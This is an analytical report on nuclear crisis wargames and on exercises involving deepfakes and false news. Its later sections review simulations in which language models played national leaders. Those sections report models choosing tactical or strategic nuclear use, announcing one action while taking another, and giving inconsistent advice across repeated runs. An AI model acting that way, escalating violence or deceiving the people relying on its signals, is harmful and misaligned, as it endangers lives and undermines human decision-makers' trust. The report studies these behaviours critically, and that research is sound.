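Even these estimates are generous, because they treat the players as independent. The players talked to each other in their rooms, so one persuasive person or a facilitator's remark could have changed several answers at once. Chance could explain the gap in nuclear alerts even in the much larger International Crisis Wargame. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more observations and would like more players from outside the United States. It also acknowledges that differences in age, gender and type of experience could have affected the results.

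More players would not solve the problem of the scripted opponent. CSIS argues that its results count against the idea that AI creates a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its rival feel less safe. But a security dilemma requires two sides that react to each other. The game could record whether Green's players chose harsher options, but not whether those options frightened Purple or Purple's AI misread them.

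The results also may not carry over to a state that fears losing its whole arsenal in a first strike, because CSIS gave both rivals a second-strike capability. Such a state could find a warning about its rival's AI much more alarming. Horowitz (2026) argues that AI's effect on stability will depend mainly on second-strike capabilities, and that states confident in theirs are less likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation.

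The lack of a large effect will not surprise sceptics. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) sees a great deal of hype about AI and deterrence, including the idea that a rival close to superintelligent AI might provoke a preventive strike. The CSIS game can't settle that dispute because, as far as the informed players knew, Purple's AI was no better than Green's. Jensen had also reached a reassuring conclusion about cyber operations. Simulations and surveys in *What do we know about cyber escalation* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) suggested that such operations give leaders a way out of a crisis and do not push them towards force.

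### Beliefs about the other side's AI

The CSIS game concerns what officials believe about a rival's AI and does not show how they would react to a false output from their own. Players had no opportunity to show automation bias, because none of them received a mistaken missile alert or had to decide whether to trust a confidence score, and the reports of Purple's attacks were true within the game.

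Studying that problem requires testing people with the software. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to reject the system's advice, especially when an attack could cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the output reduced this aversion. The study was about conventional targeting, but it measured how people responded to their own side's AI, which the CSIS game did not attempt.

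The two questions could still arise together in a real crisis. An official who believes that a rival's AI reacts very quickly may feel pressure to act on a doubtful warning from their own side before checking it. A version of the game that combined uncertainty about the rival with a false alarm could test this.

### The recommendations and the evidence

The best-supported conclusion is that governments should try to learn, before a crisis, how rivals use AI. It follows from the one significant result, and players in both groups asked for this knowledge. But the informed players received a correct estimate, and real intelligence would be less complete. Shanahan also notes that even seemingly unrelated software, such as a language model that helps with mission analysis, can amplify other influences on a nuclear decision. A government might therefore study a rival's warning system thoroughly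 and still miss other software that affected the decision.

CSIS also wants the United States to build and test more AI for crisis decisions, and to include civilian agencies and allies in the Pentagon's Global Information Dominance Exercises, which link military commands through AI. More testing makes sense because so little evidence exists. But CSIS also says that officials should "stop worrying about Skynet", the machine that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, and that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. The game supports neither statement, because its players used no AI tools and finding no difference between two small groups does not show that the two outcomes are equally likely.

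One of the report's two main findings is that states will choose their military responses differently as they learn to attack each other's battle networks. This rests largely on what players said, because their choice of target did not differ significantly between the groups. The finding is a good reason to carry out the studies CSIS proposes on how such attacks might escalate, including the risk that blinding an opponent could trigger an automatic nuclear response, but it does not yet justify changing military plans.

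Finally, CSIS proposes talks on "open algorithms" and rules against attacks on the decision and processing layers of nuclear rivals' networks. The uninformed players wanted mutual understanding, which gives some support for the talks, but the game did not test any agreement. In the discussions, the players who knew most about Purple's AI were the ones drawn to attacking its decision-making. Governments that disclosed more about their algorithms without also agreeing not to attack each other's might therefore make those algorithms more attractive targets.

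## Exercises that use fabricated images and news

In the CSIS game of early 2023, some players discussed confusing the AI that advised a rival's leaders, but the organisers did not try to deceive the players. Few exercises have included such deception. There seems to be no published nuclear exercise in which players received a forged video or satellite image and then decided whether to raise the alert.

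Two exercises come close to this report's subject. One gave American military students a suspect video and an unreliable tool for checking it, but did not involve nuclear weapons. The other simulated a nuclear crisis in South Asia, during which one team planted a false news story that alarmed the opposing team.

### A suspect video and a faulty detector

*Finding Deepfakes* (Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 90-minute exercise held in September 2023 at the National Defense University in Washington. Students played staff of an imaginary US intelligence agency. Students at their college are typically experienced officers or civil servants of similar rank. IQT, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, designed the exercise with the law firm Luminos.Law.

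Analysts at the fictional agency had used a program called FakeFinder to judge whether a video was a deepfake. The answer had grave implications because international tension was already high. The players formed the team that responds when the agency's AI fails, and took seven roles, including a data scientist, a senior analyst, a legal adviser and a deputy director.

The game opened with a report that a character in the scenario had run his own videos through FakeFinder and claimed that the results were poor. A moderator led the discussion and handed out injects that raised the stakes until a Chinese invasion of Taiwan seemed imminent. The players could report the video in time for it to be useful, or wait for human analysts to check FakeFinder's result. After a heated debate about how much confidence to express, they reported it without waiting. They were wrong, and the president's senior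 adviser sharply rebuked them.

Colonel Lisa Pagano-Wallace, an Air Force intelligence officer with 20 years' experience, played the senior analyst. She distrusted FakeFinder from the start. She tried to gain time for the human analysts and make the deputy director less certain that the video was real. She also wanted others to see the problem as a failure of the tool, not of her analysts, which set her against the data scientist. Commander Hermie Mendoza, who played the deputy director, cared more about getting people to speak openly. She thought a dispute over responsibility would distract from the decisions senior leaders had to make.

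The players had heard about the alleged fault before they decided, and at least one argued for caution, so automation bias does not fully explain the mistake. They seem to have gone ahead because they thought saying nothing was more dangerous than being wrong. Commanders who put bombers on alert after a doubtful warning reason in much the same way.

The evidence for this is thin and consists mainly of the recollections of Pagano-Wallace and Mendoza, who co-wrote the article. No second group had a reliable detector for comparison, and the designers wanted to teach a lesson rather than measure how often officers make this mistake. Mendoza concluded that people come to trust machine results over time, which may be true, but a 90-minute session with a tool already under suspicion could hardly show it.

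### What the detector got wrong

The fault in the exercise had a real basis. In 2021 IQT tested several of the best deepfake detectors from a public competition and found that one was six times more likely to label a genuine video as a deepfake if it showed an East Asian face than if it showed a White one.

To illustrate the effect of such a fault, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 videos are fakes and that the detector catches 90 of them, regardless of who appears in the video. Suppose also that it wrongly flags 5% of the genuine videos of White people and 30% of those of East Asian people, six times the rate.

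| Faces in the videos | Fakes flagged | Genuine videos flagged | Chance that a flagged video is fake | Chance that an unflagged video is genuine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 90 | 45 | 67% | 99% |
| East Asian | 90 | 270 | 25% | 98% |

The fault makes almost no difference when the detector labels a video genuine. But when it flags a video of an East Asian speaker as fake, the video is real three times out of four. In a crisis over Taiwan, analysts who trusted this detector would mostly err by discarding real evidence.

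The students apparently made the opposite error. Pagano-Wallace tried to make the deputy director less certain, which suggests that FakeFinder had classified a fake video as genuine and that the team then reported it as real. This is an inference, because Brennan and colleagues do not describe the video's content or say what the mistake was. If it is right, fixing the known fault would not have prevented the team's error, because the detector can also miss fakes.

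### A false report about submarines

The British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a London think tank, held two crisis simulations in Bahrain in February 2026. The Indian and Pakistani participants had come for unofficial talks, known as Track 2 or Track 1.5 diplomacy. *Addressing Future Nuclear Crisis Scenarios in South Asia through a Responsibility-Based Approach* (Wheeler, Sooi and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulations.

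The players represented two invented nuclear powers, Yellow and Purple, which closely resembled India and Pakistan. In the first simulation, each played the country most like their own, and in the second they switched sides. Each team had eight roles, including a head of government and a military officer with a hotline to the other side.

The scenario begins in August 2028 with an explosion that kills civilians in Yellow's capital. Two weeks later, Yellow bombs an alleged terrorist camp in Purple. The teams then chose their own actions over four rounds, with up to six diplomatic, informational, military or economic actions in each. BASIC's staff judged the results and announced them at the start of the next round. Unlike the CSIS players in 2023, who faced a scripted rival, these teams played against people who could react to them.

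In the second simulation both sides attacked military bases and then oil refineries. Purple also convened its nuclear command body and moved short-range nuclear weapons forward. The BASIC report places these steps in round two in its timeline but in round three in its text.

In round three, Purple leaked a false story to the BBC and Reuters that observers had sighted nuclear submarines armed with ballistic missiles in a Purple port. In the story, the submarines belonged to Red, a country modelled on China, and their crews were training with Purple's. BASIC's staff passed this to Yellow as news. Yellow's military operations officer spoke of an "imminent risk" of a nuclear attack by Purple and found the cooperation with Red especially alarming. According to Wheeler and colleagues, this report worried Yellow more than anything else, even though Purple had actually moved nuclear weapons and set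 off a non-nuclear device above the atmosphere to damage electronics.

This is the clearest case of false evidence affecting players in a nuclear exercise. Wheeler and colleagues do not connect it with any change in Yellow's nuclear readiness, and the two sides agreed a ceasefire in the next round. They attribute the ceasefire partly to a growing fear that the crisis was slipping out of control and partly to each side's belief that it could now claim victory at home. The submarine story may have added to that fear and so helped to end the fighting, though the same fear could have led other leaders to order a nuclear alert.

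Yellow's alarm doesn't show that its players were gullible, because players usually have to accept the news that organisers give them in order to play. Yellow's diplomats could have asked to meet Red, which BASIC's staff played, but Wheeler and colleagues mention no attempt to check the story that way. A real government would also have had satellite images of the port. The fake was only a written rumour that the players had invented, so the simulation doesn't show how much a convincing image would have added.

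A similar rumour spread during a real crisis in 2019. Michael Kugelman, a South Asia specialist, described it in the Stimson Center's *Disinformation and Crisis Escalation in South Asia* (2022), a webinar transcript. A Pakistani television journalist with about half a million followers posted that Indian submarines were reportedly moving towards Karachi. Kugelman recalled that Pakistan's military then said there was no such movement, and the danger passed. Pakistan had good reason to find out the truth, because the submarines would have threatened it. In the BASIC simulation, however, only Purple knew that the report was false, and Purple wanted Yellow to believe it.

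### Other exercises with false information

Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detectors, makes the strongest claim about deepfakes and military decisions. It made fake videos for a NATO experiment that put experienced operational planners in a non-nuclear scenario. The planners also received detailed, verified reports that there was no imminent threat. The company says they repeatedly ignored these reports in favour of a single fabricated video.

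If accurate, this finding is important because the planners had the correct information. But Reality Defender gains from the finding, and Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness* relies on the company's account. A NATO report giving the number of planners and their decisions with and without the video would be much better evidence. Reality Defender concludes that armed forces urgently need automated detection, but an automated detector caused the difficulties of the students in Washington.

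The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* describes a nuclear exercise in which disinformation also came up. Leaders of four fictional nuclear powers tried to communicate after damage to undersea cables had cut internet and secure military links. More technical failures followed, and the players had to work with unreliable and incomplete information. A preliminary finding was that disinformation and differences in what each side knew can be destabilising in a nuclear crisis. The exercise was mainly about failing communications, so it's hard to tell how much of the trouble came from false rather than missing information.

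The Stimson Center ran a simulation of India–Pakistan escalation at a September 2019 workshop with more than 25 American, British, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani analysts. The workshop's questions included the media's growing role in forming public opinion, a much broader subject than fabricated evidence. Stimson's 2022 webinar dealt directly with disinformation, but its speakers only described hypothetical scenarios. Sylvia Mishra, who later helped organise the IST workshop on AI in nuclear command, imagined a deepfake of a South Asian leader resorting to nuclear weapons.

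### When leaders believe a fake

Fabricated evidence could affect a nuclear crisis in at least three ways. Leaders might believe it, the public might believe it and pressure leaders, or officials might dismiss true evidence because they know fakes exist.

In the BASIC simulation, a false report alarmed the people playing leaders. The students in Washington seem to have accepted a fake, as did the NATO planners if Reality Defender is right. None of these exercises connects a fake to a decision to raise a nuclear alert. The argument that a fake could lead to such a decision rests on experts' reasoning.

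Dumbacher (2025) argues in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, that a fake that deceived the American president for even a few minutes could be disastrous. The president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone, and both the United States and Russia are prepared to launch on warning. Dumbacher notes that President Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. After watching one, an American leader might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an attack on an ally.

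Dumbacher writes that officials would try to verify a warning with both classified and unclassified sources, such as satellite data on known military sites.

This reply is strong when the fake is about missiles already in the air, because a forged video doesn't produce heat that a satellite can detect or a track on radar. Checking satellite and radar data also exposed the false attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in November 1979, which was far more persuasive than a video on a phone.

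The reply is weaker when the fake concerns intentions. If a forged recording shows a foreign leader deciding to strike tomorrow, no sensor can refute it before then. Satellites might show that the other side's forces are quiet, but an enemy planning a surprise attack would try to keep them quiet. Officials might also order an alert as a precaution while still checking. Even a fake that only makes leaders expect an attack can make the next false alarm more convincing.

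Dumbacher gives two further reasons for doubt. Officials would also look at social media and foreign news for context, so the material they use for checking could itself contain a fake. And policymakers may believe "what their own eyes and devices tell them" over an intelligence assessment. The NATO planners reportedly behaved much like this. The students' exercise also showed a problem with the intelligence agency itself, since leaders would have relied on it to expose a fake, but its checking tool was faulty.

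The reply is a good reason to think that a deepfake alone is unlikely to lead the United States to launch, but a weaker reason to think that one wouldn't cause an alert. It also depends on having good sensors and time to consult them. A country with few satellites, or with an enemy only minutes away, can check much less.

Dumbacher's best-known recommendation is to keep AI out of early warning and nuclear command, apart from simple tasks such as turning on backup power. That would reduce the risk of an AI system falsely reporting an attack, but it would not stop a deepfake from reaching the president's phone. Other proposals in her essay address that problem better. She wants intelligence agencies to track where AI-derived information came from and to tell policymakers when data is synthetic. She also wants participants in critical national security conference calls to consider only verified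 and unaltered data. She suggests that the law might give intelligence staff a set time to check the information behind a decision to use nuclear weapons. She argues that accuracy should come before speed because the United States could retaliate even after absorbing an attack.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) published three hypothetical scenarios by Herbert Lin, in which AI distorts what leaders perceive, contaminates their intelligence and confuses the signals that nuclear powers send each other. Brookings, a Washington think tank, warns that deepfakes could be used to fake orders from military leaders. Such fakes could affect nuclear alerts because someone other than the president can order an alert, as happened in June 1980.

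### When the public believes a fake

A leader who knows a video is false may still have to deal with millions of people who think it's real. In the Stimson webinar, Kugelman described a false post that accuses a religious or ethnic group of an atrocity and sends angry crowds into the streets. He said similar false claims had led to attacks in India and Sri Lanka. A false story like this about a foreign enemy could make it harder for a government to show restraint.

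The BASIC players felt this kind of pressure, but fabricated evidence did not cause it. The organisers used injects in the first round to create public anger on both sides. The players kept returning to the risk of looking weak at home, and even when they discussed a way out, they usually wanted to strike first. Purple's leader worried that Yellow's nationalist press was pushing its government into a corner. One of Purple's information ministers, who wanted calmer news, responded by suggesting cyberattacks on Yellow's media centres to "neutralize the poison".

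This shows that experienced people take public opinion seriously in a simulated crisis, though the organisers had told them that the public was angry. To test the effect of fakes, an exercise would need to compare groups whose public believed a forged video with groups whose public had not seen one. No published nuclear exercise appears to have done this.

Public opinion also affected how the second simulation ended. Purple's leader wanted "a narrative of victory" for people at home, and by the last round both teams thought they had one. A convincing fake could prevent a leader from claiming victory. In *A Live-Streamed Crisis*, Neog mentions forged recordings from May 2025 in which Indian and Pakistani leaders seemed to apologise or concede defeat. A leader whose citizens think he has surrendered has more reason to keep fighting, at least until the government can expose the forgery.

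Wheeler and colleagues suggest independent fact-checking and a code of conduct in which both countries would agree not to spread deepfakes in a crisis. Both ideas are sensible, but they draw on the 2025 fighting and the discussions after the simulations, and neither team tried them during play. Purple's submarine story also shows how tempting it would be to break such a code, because the lie alarmed Purple's enemy and had no bad consequences for Purple.

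### When officials dismiss true evidence

Sharon Weiner, a professor of international relations at American University, told Coda Story about the opposite danger, that officials may distrust sound data because they assume the adversary would fake it. Officials then can't trust their own assessment of what they have found, and Weiner sees "no way out of that problem". In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, an unnamed American counter-intelligence official predicts that AI deception will undermine confidence in all intelligence gathering. The players in IST's first exercise similarly worried about poisoned data.

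These are arguments and fears, and there seems to be no nuclear exercise in which players rejected a genuine image or report because they thought AI had made it. IQT's tests of deepfake detectors show how a faulty tool could encourage this mistake, but they did not include the officials who would use it.

Dismissing evidence is sometimes right. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Coda Story about a preliminary launch command sent by mistake in Russia. Only one division command post followed the procedure. The others concluded that the command was an error because tension had not risen beforehand. They were right, but the same reasoning would have led them to ignore a real command that came without prior tension.

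The effect of dismissing true evidence also depends on what that evidence shows. If officials dismiss a real sign of attack, they may fail to raise the alert. If they dismiss a real sign that the enemy is backing down, they may keep the alert in place or attack again.

Something close to the second case happened at the end of the BASIC simulation. Purple had agreed to a ceasefire over the hotline, but Yellow's defence minister later said his team had thought it was a bluff. One of Yellow's information ministers wanted "One more hit" before accepting. The team decided against another attack, but its leader kept Yellow's forces on high alert.

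Wheeler and colleagues attribute this suspicion to deep distrust between the two sides. The ceasefire offer was authentic, and Yellow apparently didn't know that the submarine story was false. The players still doubted the offer enough to consider another strike on a country that had just moved its nuclear weapons forward.

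## Simulated crises played by language models

People made the decisions in all the exercises described so far, but writers on AI and nuclear alert also often cite model-played simulations, in which language models decide. The numbers are striking, and researchers can produce a lot of them, because a model can play hundreds of games in a few hours. These simulations measure which option a model's output selects when its instructions put it in a leader's place. (A model "chooses" an option here only in that sense.)

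### The same crisis for experts and models

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave an invented crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts in 48 teams, and then to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Newer models have long since replaced all three, so this early study is now mostly of historical interest.

In the scenario, small boats of China's maritime militia crowd an American aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The group's commander wants to switch on an AI defence system that selects targets and can fire without a human. Each team advises the president on how to use it. Regardless of the team's advice, the system has killed Chinese militia members by the second move, and the team plans a response.

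The organisers randomly assigned teams to read that the system had assessed threats correctly either 70–85% or 95–99% of the time in tests. A system in the lower range would make between three and 30 times as many mistakes as one in the higher range, but the study found no effect of this difference on the human teams. How well the crew had trained on the system had no detectable effect either. The teams did respond to China's behaviour in the second move, when it either claimed control of the sea and air around Taiwan or called for calm.

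The accuracy result is probably the study's most useful one for AI early warning, because it concerns people, and officials may well be given a similar figure with a warning. But it is weak evidence that officials would ignore the figure. If the teams split evenly, there were about 24 at each level of accuracy, so a difference of up to about 28 percentage points in how often they chose an option could have gone undetected. Each team also saw only one figure, and 70–85% may sound good enough to someone who has not seen 99%.

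The stated accuracy had no detectable effect on the models' choices either. GPT-3.5's rate did not differ significantly from the experts' on 16 of the 21 possible actions, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less by this count. GPT-4 and GPT-4o more often let the AI system pick targets while a human decided whether to fire. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels about 17 percentage points more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though these included avoiding escalation.

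A single model wrote the whole team's discussion, and its simulated players seldom disagreed. The results did not differ significantly when the instructions described all the players as strict pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths. A government therefore could not have used these models to learn how a cautious cabinet and a reckless one would respond to the same doubtful alarm.

Lamparth and colleagues also scored how aggressive each plan was, using a classification they call subjective. It counted gathering foreign intelligence as aggressive. In a warning crisis, officials may do this to check an alarm, so a high score would not necessarily mean a more dangerous response.

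### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The 2024 scenario offered no nuclear options. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London put language models in charge of both sides of a nuclear crisis. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since superseded all three. Each model played each of the other two six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

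Every turn had three stages:

1. **Reflection.** The model assessed the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own ability to forecast.
2. **Forecast.** It predicted the opponent's next action and stated its confidence.
3. **Decision.** It produced a public signal of what it intended and a private action, which could differ from the signal. It also had to explain how the action fitted its forecast.

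The text from each stage went into the next, so the reasoning came before the choice. Payne acknowledges that this doesn't prove the reasoning caused the choice. Both sides acted at the same time, each without seeing the other's move first.

The models picked their actions from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. They saw a description of each step but not the number Payne had given it. Each model played 14 sides in total, counting both sides of the game against itself. Payne's percentages convert to these numbers:

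| Highest level reached at least once | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear signalling or above | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of strategic attack or above | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2, both by accident |

The differences between the models are less certain than they look, because the 95% intervals for tactical use overlap. They run from about 57% to 98% for Claude and from 35% to 87% for GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when losing.

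### What the 95% refers to

Published accounts differ on what Payne's best-known figure, 95%, measures. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) gives it as the share of simulations with tactical nuclear use. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gives it both for tactical use and for games in which at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling.

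The paper reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of the games (20 of 21), and that at least one side reached the level Payne calls tactical nuclear use in 95% (also 20 of 21). At least one side signalled in every game. The only game without tactical use was GPT-5.2 against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

Even the figure for nuclear use may be a little high. It covers every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, but two of the higher steps are threats of strategic attack. Payne notes that such threats came before any nuclear use on three occasions. If no nuclear strike followed in those games, there were strikes in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%.

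Neither figure measures nuclear alert. Payne's signalling category combines alerts with posturing and demonstrations. The lowest nuclear step on the ladder is an announcement that nuclear weapons are "under consideration", and the next is moving tactical weapons forward. A model could not quietly raise readiness while it waited for a second report.

### Deadlines and a warning nobody could check

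GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use on one of the six sides it played in open-ended games and on all eight it played in games with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time.

This matters for early warning because a missile's flight time is also a deadline. But the deadline scenarios differed in other ways. In one, defeat meant the destruction of the government, and in another the loser forfeited a whole mineral deposit. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

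One of these scenarios resembles an early-warning problem more closely than anything else in the study. Intelligence agencies report "with high confidence" that the opponent is in the final stages of preparing a massive nuclear strike. According to the briefing, failure to strike first "means certain destruction". In one game with this scenario, Gemini chose strategic nuclear war by the fourth turn. This was the only time in the tournament that a model deliberately chose that option.

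Claude began another of these games by returning its forces to their starting positions. Its stated reason was that confidence in the intelligence was only "moderate with significant gaps". That phrase came from a general profile of the rival, which the model had also received, and it conflicted with the "high confidence" in the scenario. The model had nobody to ask which rating applied to the report of an imminent strike, as a careful analyst would have done.

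The scenario seems to have given both sides the same warning before either had acted, so in one sense the warning was false, though Payne did not design it as a false alarm. The models had no sensors to consult, and no other groups played the same crisis without the warning. The briefing also came close to ordering a first strike, so the choice of nuclear war may show only that a model followed its instructions.

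Accidents created a different kind of misunderstanding, in which the opponent saw a real action but had to guess the intention behind it. A Soviet officer would have faced a similar problem on seeing American bomber crews start their engines in June 1980. In the games, each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that took it knew that this was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games and caused both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars.

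### The same question five times

Two of the researchers behind the 2023 CSIS game have since tested models on a much larger scale. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied which country the model advised and added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each of 9,514 prompts five times, with the options in random order.

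The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Their developers had released successors to at least six of them by October 2026.

In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The share of answers that chose nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM). Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

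Part of the gap between that 2% and Payne's 95% comes from counting different things. Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while Payne counts whole games, which contained about 31 decisions on average. Even if a model chose nuclear use in only 2% of independent decisions, about 47% of games that long would include it at least once. Payne's tables suggest a rate between 4% and 11% per decision. Out of roughly 650 decisions, they list 28 at or above the level of tactical use that came before a game's last turn, and at most 42 more could have come on a last turn. The models in his games were therefore more aggressive than those in the benchmark, but the difference was much smaller than the one between 95% and 2%.

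The benchmark's most relevant finding for warning is that models often contradicted themselves. When a model answered the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of these prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two analysts who asked the same software the same question could give their superiors opposite advice, and an analyst who asked only once would not know that the answer was unstable.

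Three models also chose nuclear options more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points, when added sentences stated that the country's survival was in danger and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. A false report of an attack could also persuade a leader that survival was at stake. But the benchmark always added the threat and the suggestion of a strike together, so their effects can't be separated. The country being advised made a larger difference. On average, models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This gap may partly reflect what they had learned about real nuclear doctrines.

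The five options did not include a nuclear alert or, as Jensen and colleagues acknowledge, a request for more information, which is often the best response to a doubtful warning. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, models chose it 19% of the time.

### Why models escalate

League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected escalation when they had AI players run two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. In the first version of their game, the players set their own goals and described their moves freely. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second version, one side, Red, also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, without nuclear demonstrations.

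In the third version, the designers gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms. This time the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suggest that the aims a game sets may explain escalation better than anything built into the models. However, they ran each version only a few times and do not name the model.

Payne's rules give this idea some support. After each turn, the side that had taken the more escalatory action gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game. Threats of strategic attack also counted for less until someone had used a nuclear weapon. Since the models could see the results of earlier turns, their choices may partly reflect what the game rewarded.

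Panda and Reddie offer another explanation, based on the texts that developers use to train models. Classic works on nuclear strategy analyse threats and resolve at length but devote much less space to how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from those doubts.

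Both explanations are probably partly right. Training alone can't explain why GPT-5.2 was much more restrained without a deadline, since the same model played in both conditions. Eight models also gave very different answers to identical prompts in the benchmark, which the game's structure alone can't explain. League and Dawson sensibly propose testing this by running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, separately varying the goals and the way players enter their moves.

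Payne suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people rate highly, made GPT-5.2 restrained, and that a deadline could overcome the restraint. Panda and Reddie also report that Payne blames escalation on this training, which is nearly the reverse of his hypothesis.

### Models as stand-ins for people

Panda and Reddie mainly object that a wargame is a way to study human judgement, and a game played by models produces data about models instead. Reddie co-wrote IST's report on BOUNDAR(ies), where the useful evidence was how officials talked about software they did not trust. A game without officials can't produce such evidence. It also leaves out automation bias, which the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* lists among the human failings that AI decision support can trigger.

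The objection is convincing against using these results to predict what a president would do. In the one study here that compared models with people, the two groups differed on many individual actions, and the models could not reproduce differences between players. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an exercise that tested whether experts would find an AI-played Russia realistic in an Arctic conflict with NATO. Their approval would be useful to a game designer, but behaviour that looks realistic can still be a poor guide to what Russia would do.

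League and Dawson accept that games between models reveal much more about the models than about how people would fight a war, but argue that the models are worth studying because people and AI may increasingly make such decisions together. Jensen and colleagues add that models may shape the assessments and options that reach human decision-makers. This has already happened below the nuclear level, in the American intelligence report of spring 2026 that contained a chatbot's error.

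This reply is a good reason to study models, but it also changes what the studies need to measure. A model that drafts an assessment has to describe an uncertain signal accurately, including the reasons to doubt it, rather than choose between a threat and a strike. In another of League and Dawson's experiments, a set of Napoleonic wargames, the AI player for France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened in the game. A model that summarised a new crisis in the same way might repeat a familiar story and miss the reading that didn't fit.

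Asking the model again would be a poor check on its answer. League and Dawson point out that every run of a model shares the same biases, so repetition makes the answer more precise but not more accurate. Five matching drafts from one model are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to five independent ones.

None of the four studies reports a test in which some players received a false alarm or fabricated evidence and others did not:

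| Study | Who played | Nuclear alert as an option | Closest thing to false information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–China crisis (2024) | Experts and three models, separately | No | An AI weapon's deadly mistake, which players knew about |
| 21-game tournament (2026) | Three models | Only within nuclear signalling | A scripted warning that nobody could check, and hidden accidents |
| Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark (2026) | Eight models | No | Added sentences about a threat to survival |
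| Red–Blue border game (2026) | Unnamed AI players | Players described their own moves | None reported |

Payne's models misled each other by announcing one action and taking another, but a false announcement is different from a forged video or a corrupted sensor reading. His paper is also unclear on whether the opponent could read an announcement before acting. In one passage, announcements are the only channel of communication within a turn, but in another they become visible only on the next turn.

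Games in which people work with a model's output would come closer to the problem of warning. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes games run by a CIA team and IQT, which helped design the deepfake exercise. In these games, intelligence officers use AI assistants in simulated versions of their future work. A similar game could give some officers a model's summary of a false missile warning and others the raw readings, to test whether the summary made officers more likely to recommend an alert.

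## Two real crises compared with the games

In two recent crises, real officials faced situations like those in the wargames. In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought while fabricated videos and reports spread in both countries. In the spring of 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship after a chatbot misidentified its cargo. These cases give some idea of whether people behave like the players when the consequences are real. But two cases can't show how often fakes or AI errors mislead governments, and most of what the officials saw and said is still secret.

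### Fabricated news in May 2025

The fighting began after gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir, in April 2025. India responded by striking what it called terrorist bases in Pakistan. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026), counts the fighting as one of six armed conflicts between states in 2025, up from three in 2024.

*Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026), a paper for SIPRI, describes AI-generated content that promoted false stories of captured territory and successful attacks on strategic targets. Mainstream news outlets in both countries broadcast such stories, which also spread on social media.

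One confirmed fake, an altered video in which a Pakistani general appeared to admit that his country had lost aircraft, spread this way. It appeared online and news outlets broadcast it before it was corrected. Viewers who missed the correction had little reason to doubt what they had seen. A denial from Pakistan alone would not have convinced a sceptic, since Pakistan might also have called the video a fake if it really had lost aircraft.

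The video could hardly have deceived Pakistan's leaders, who knew their own losses. India's commanders could have compared it with their radar data and their pilots' reports. The public in both countries had none of this information, so the video was much more likely to affect a nuclear crisis through public opinion than by deceiving a head of government.

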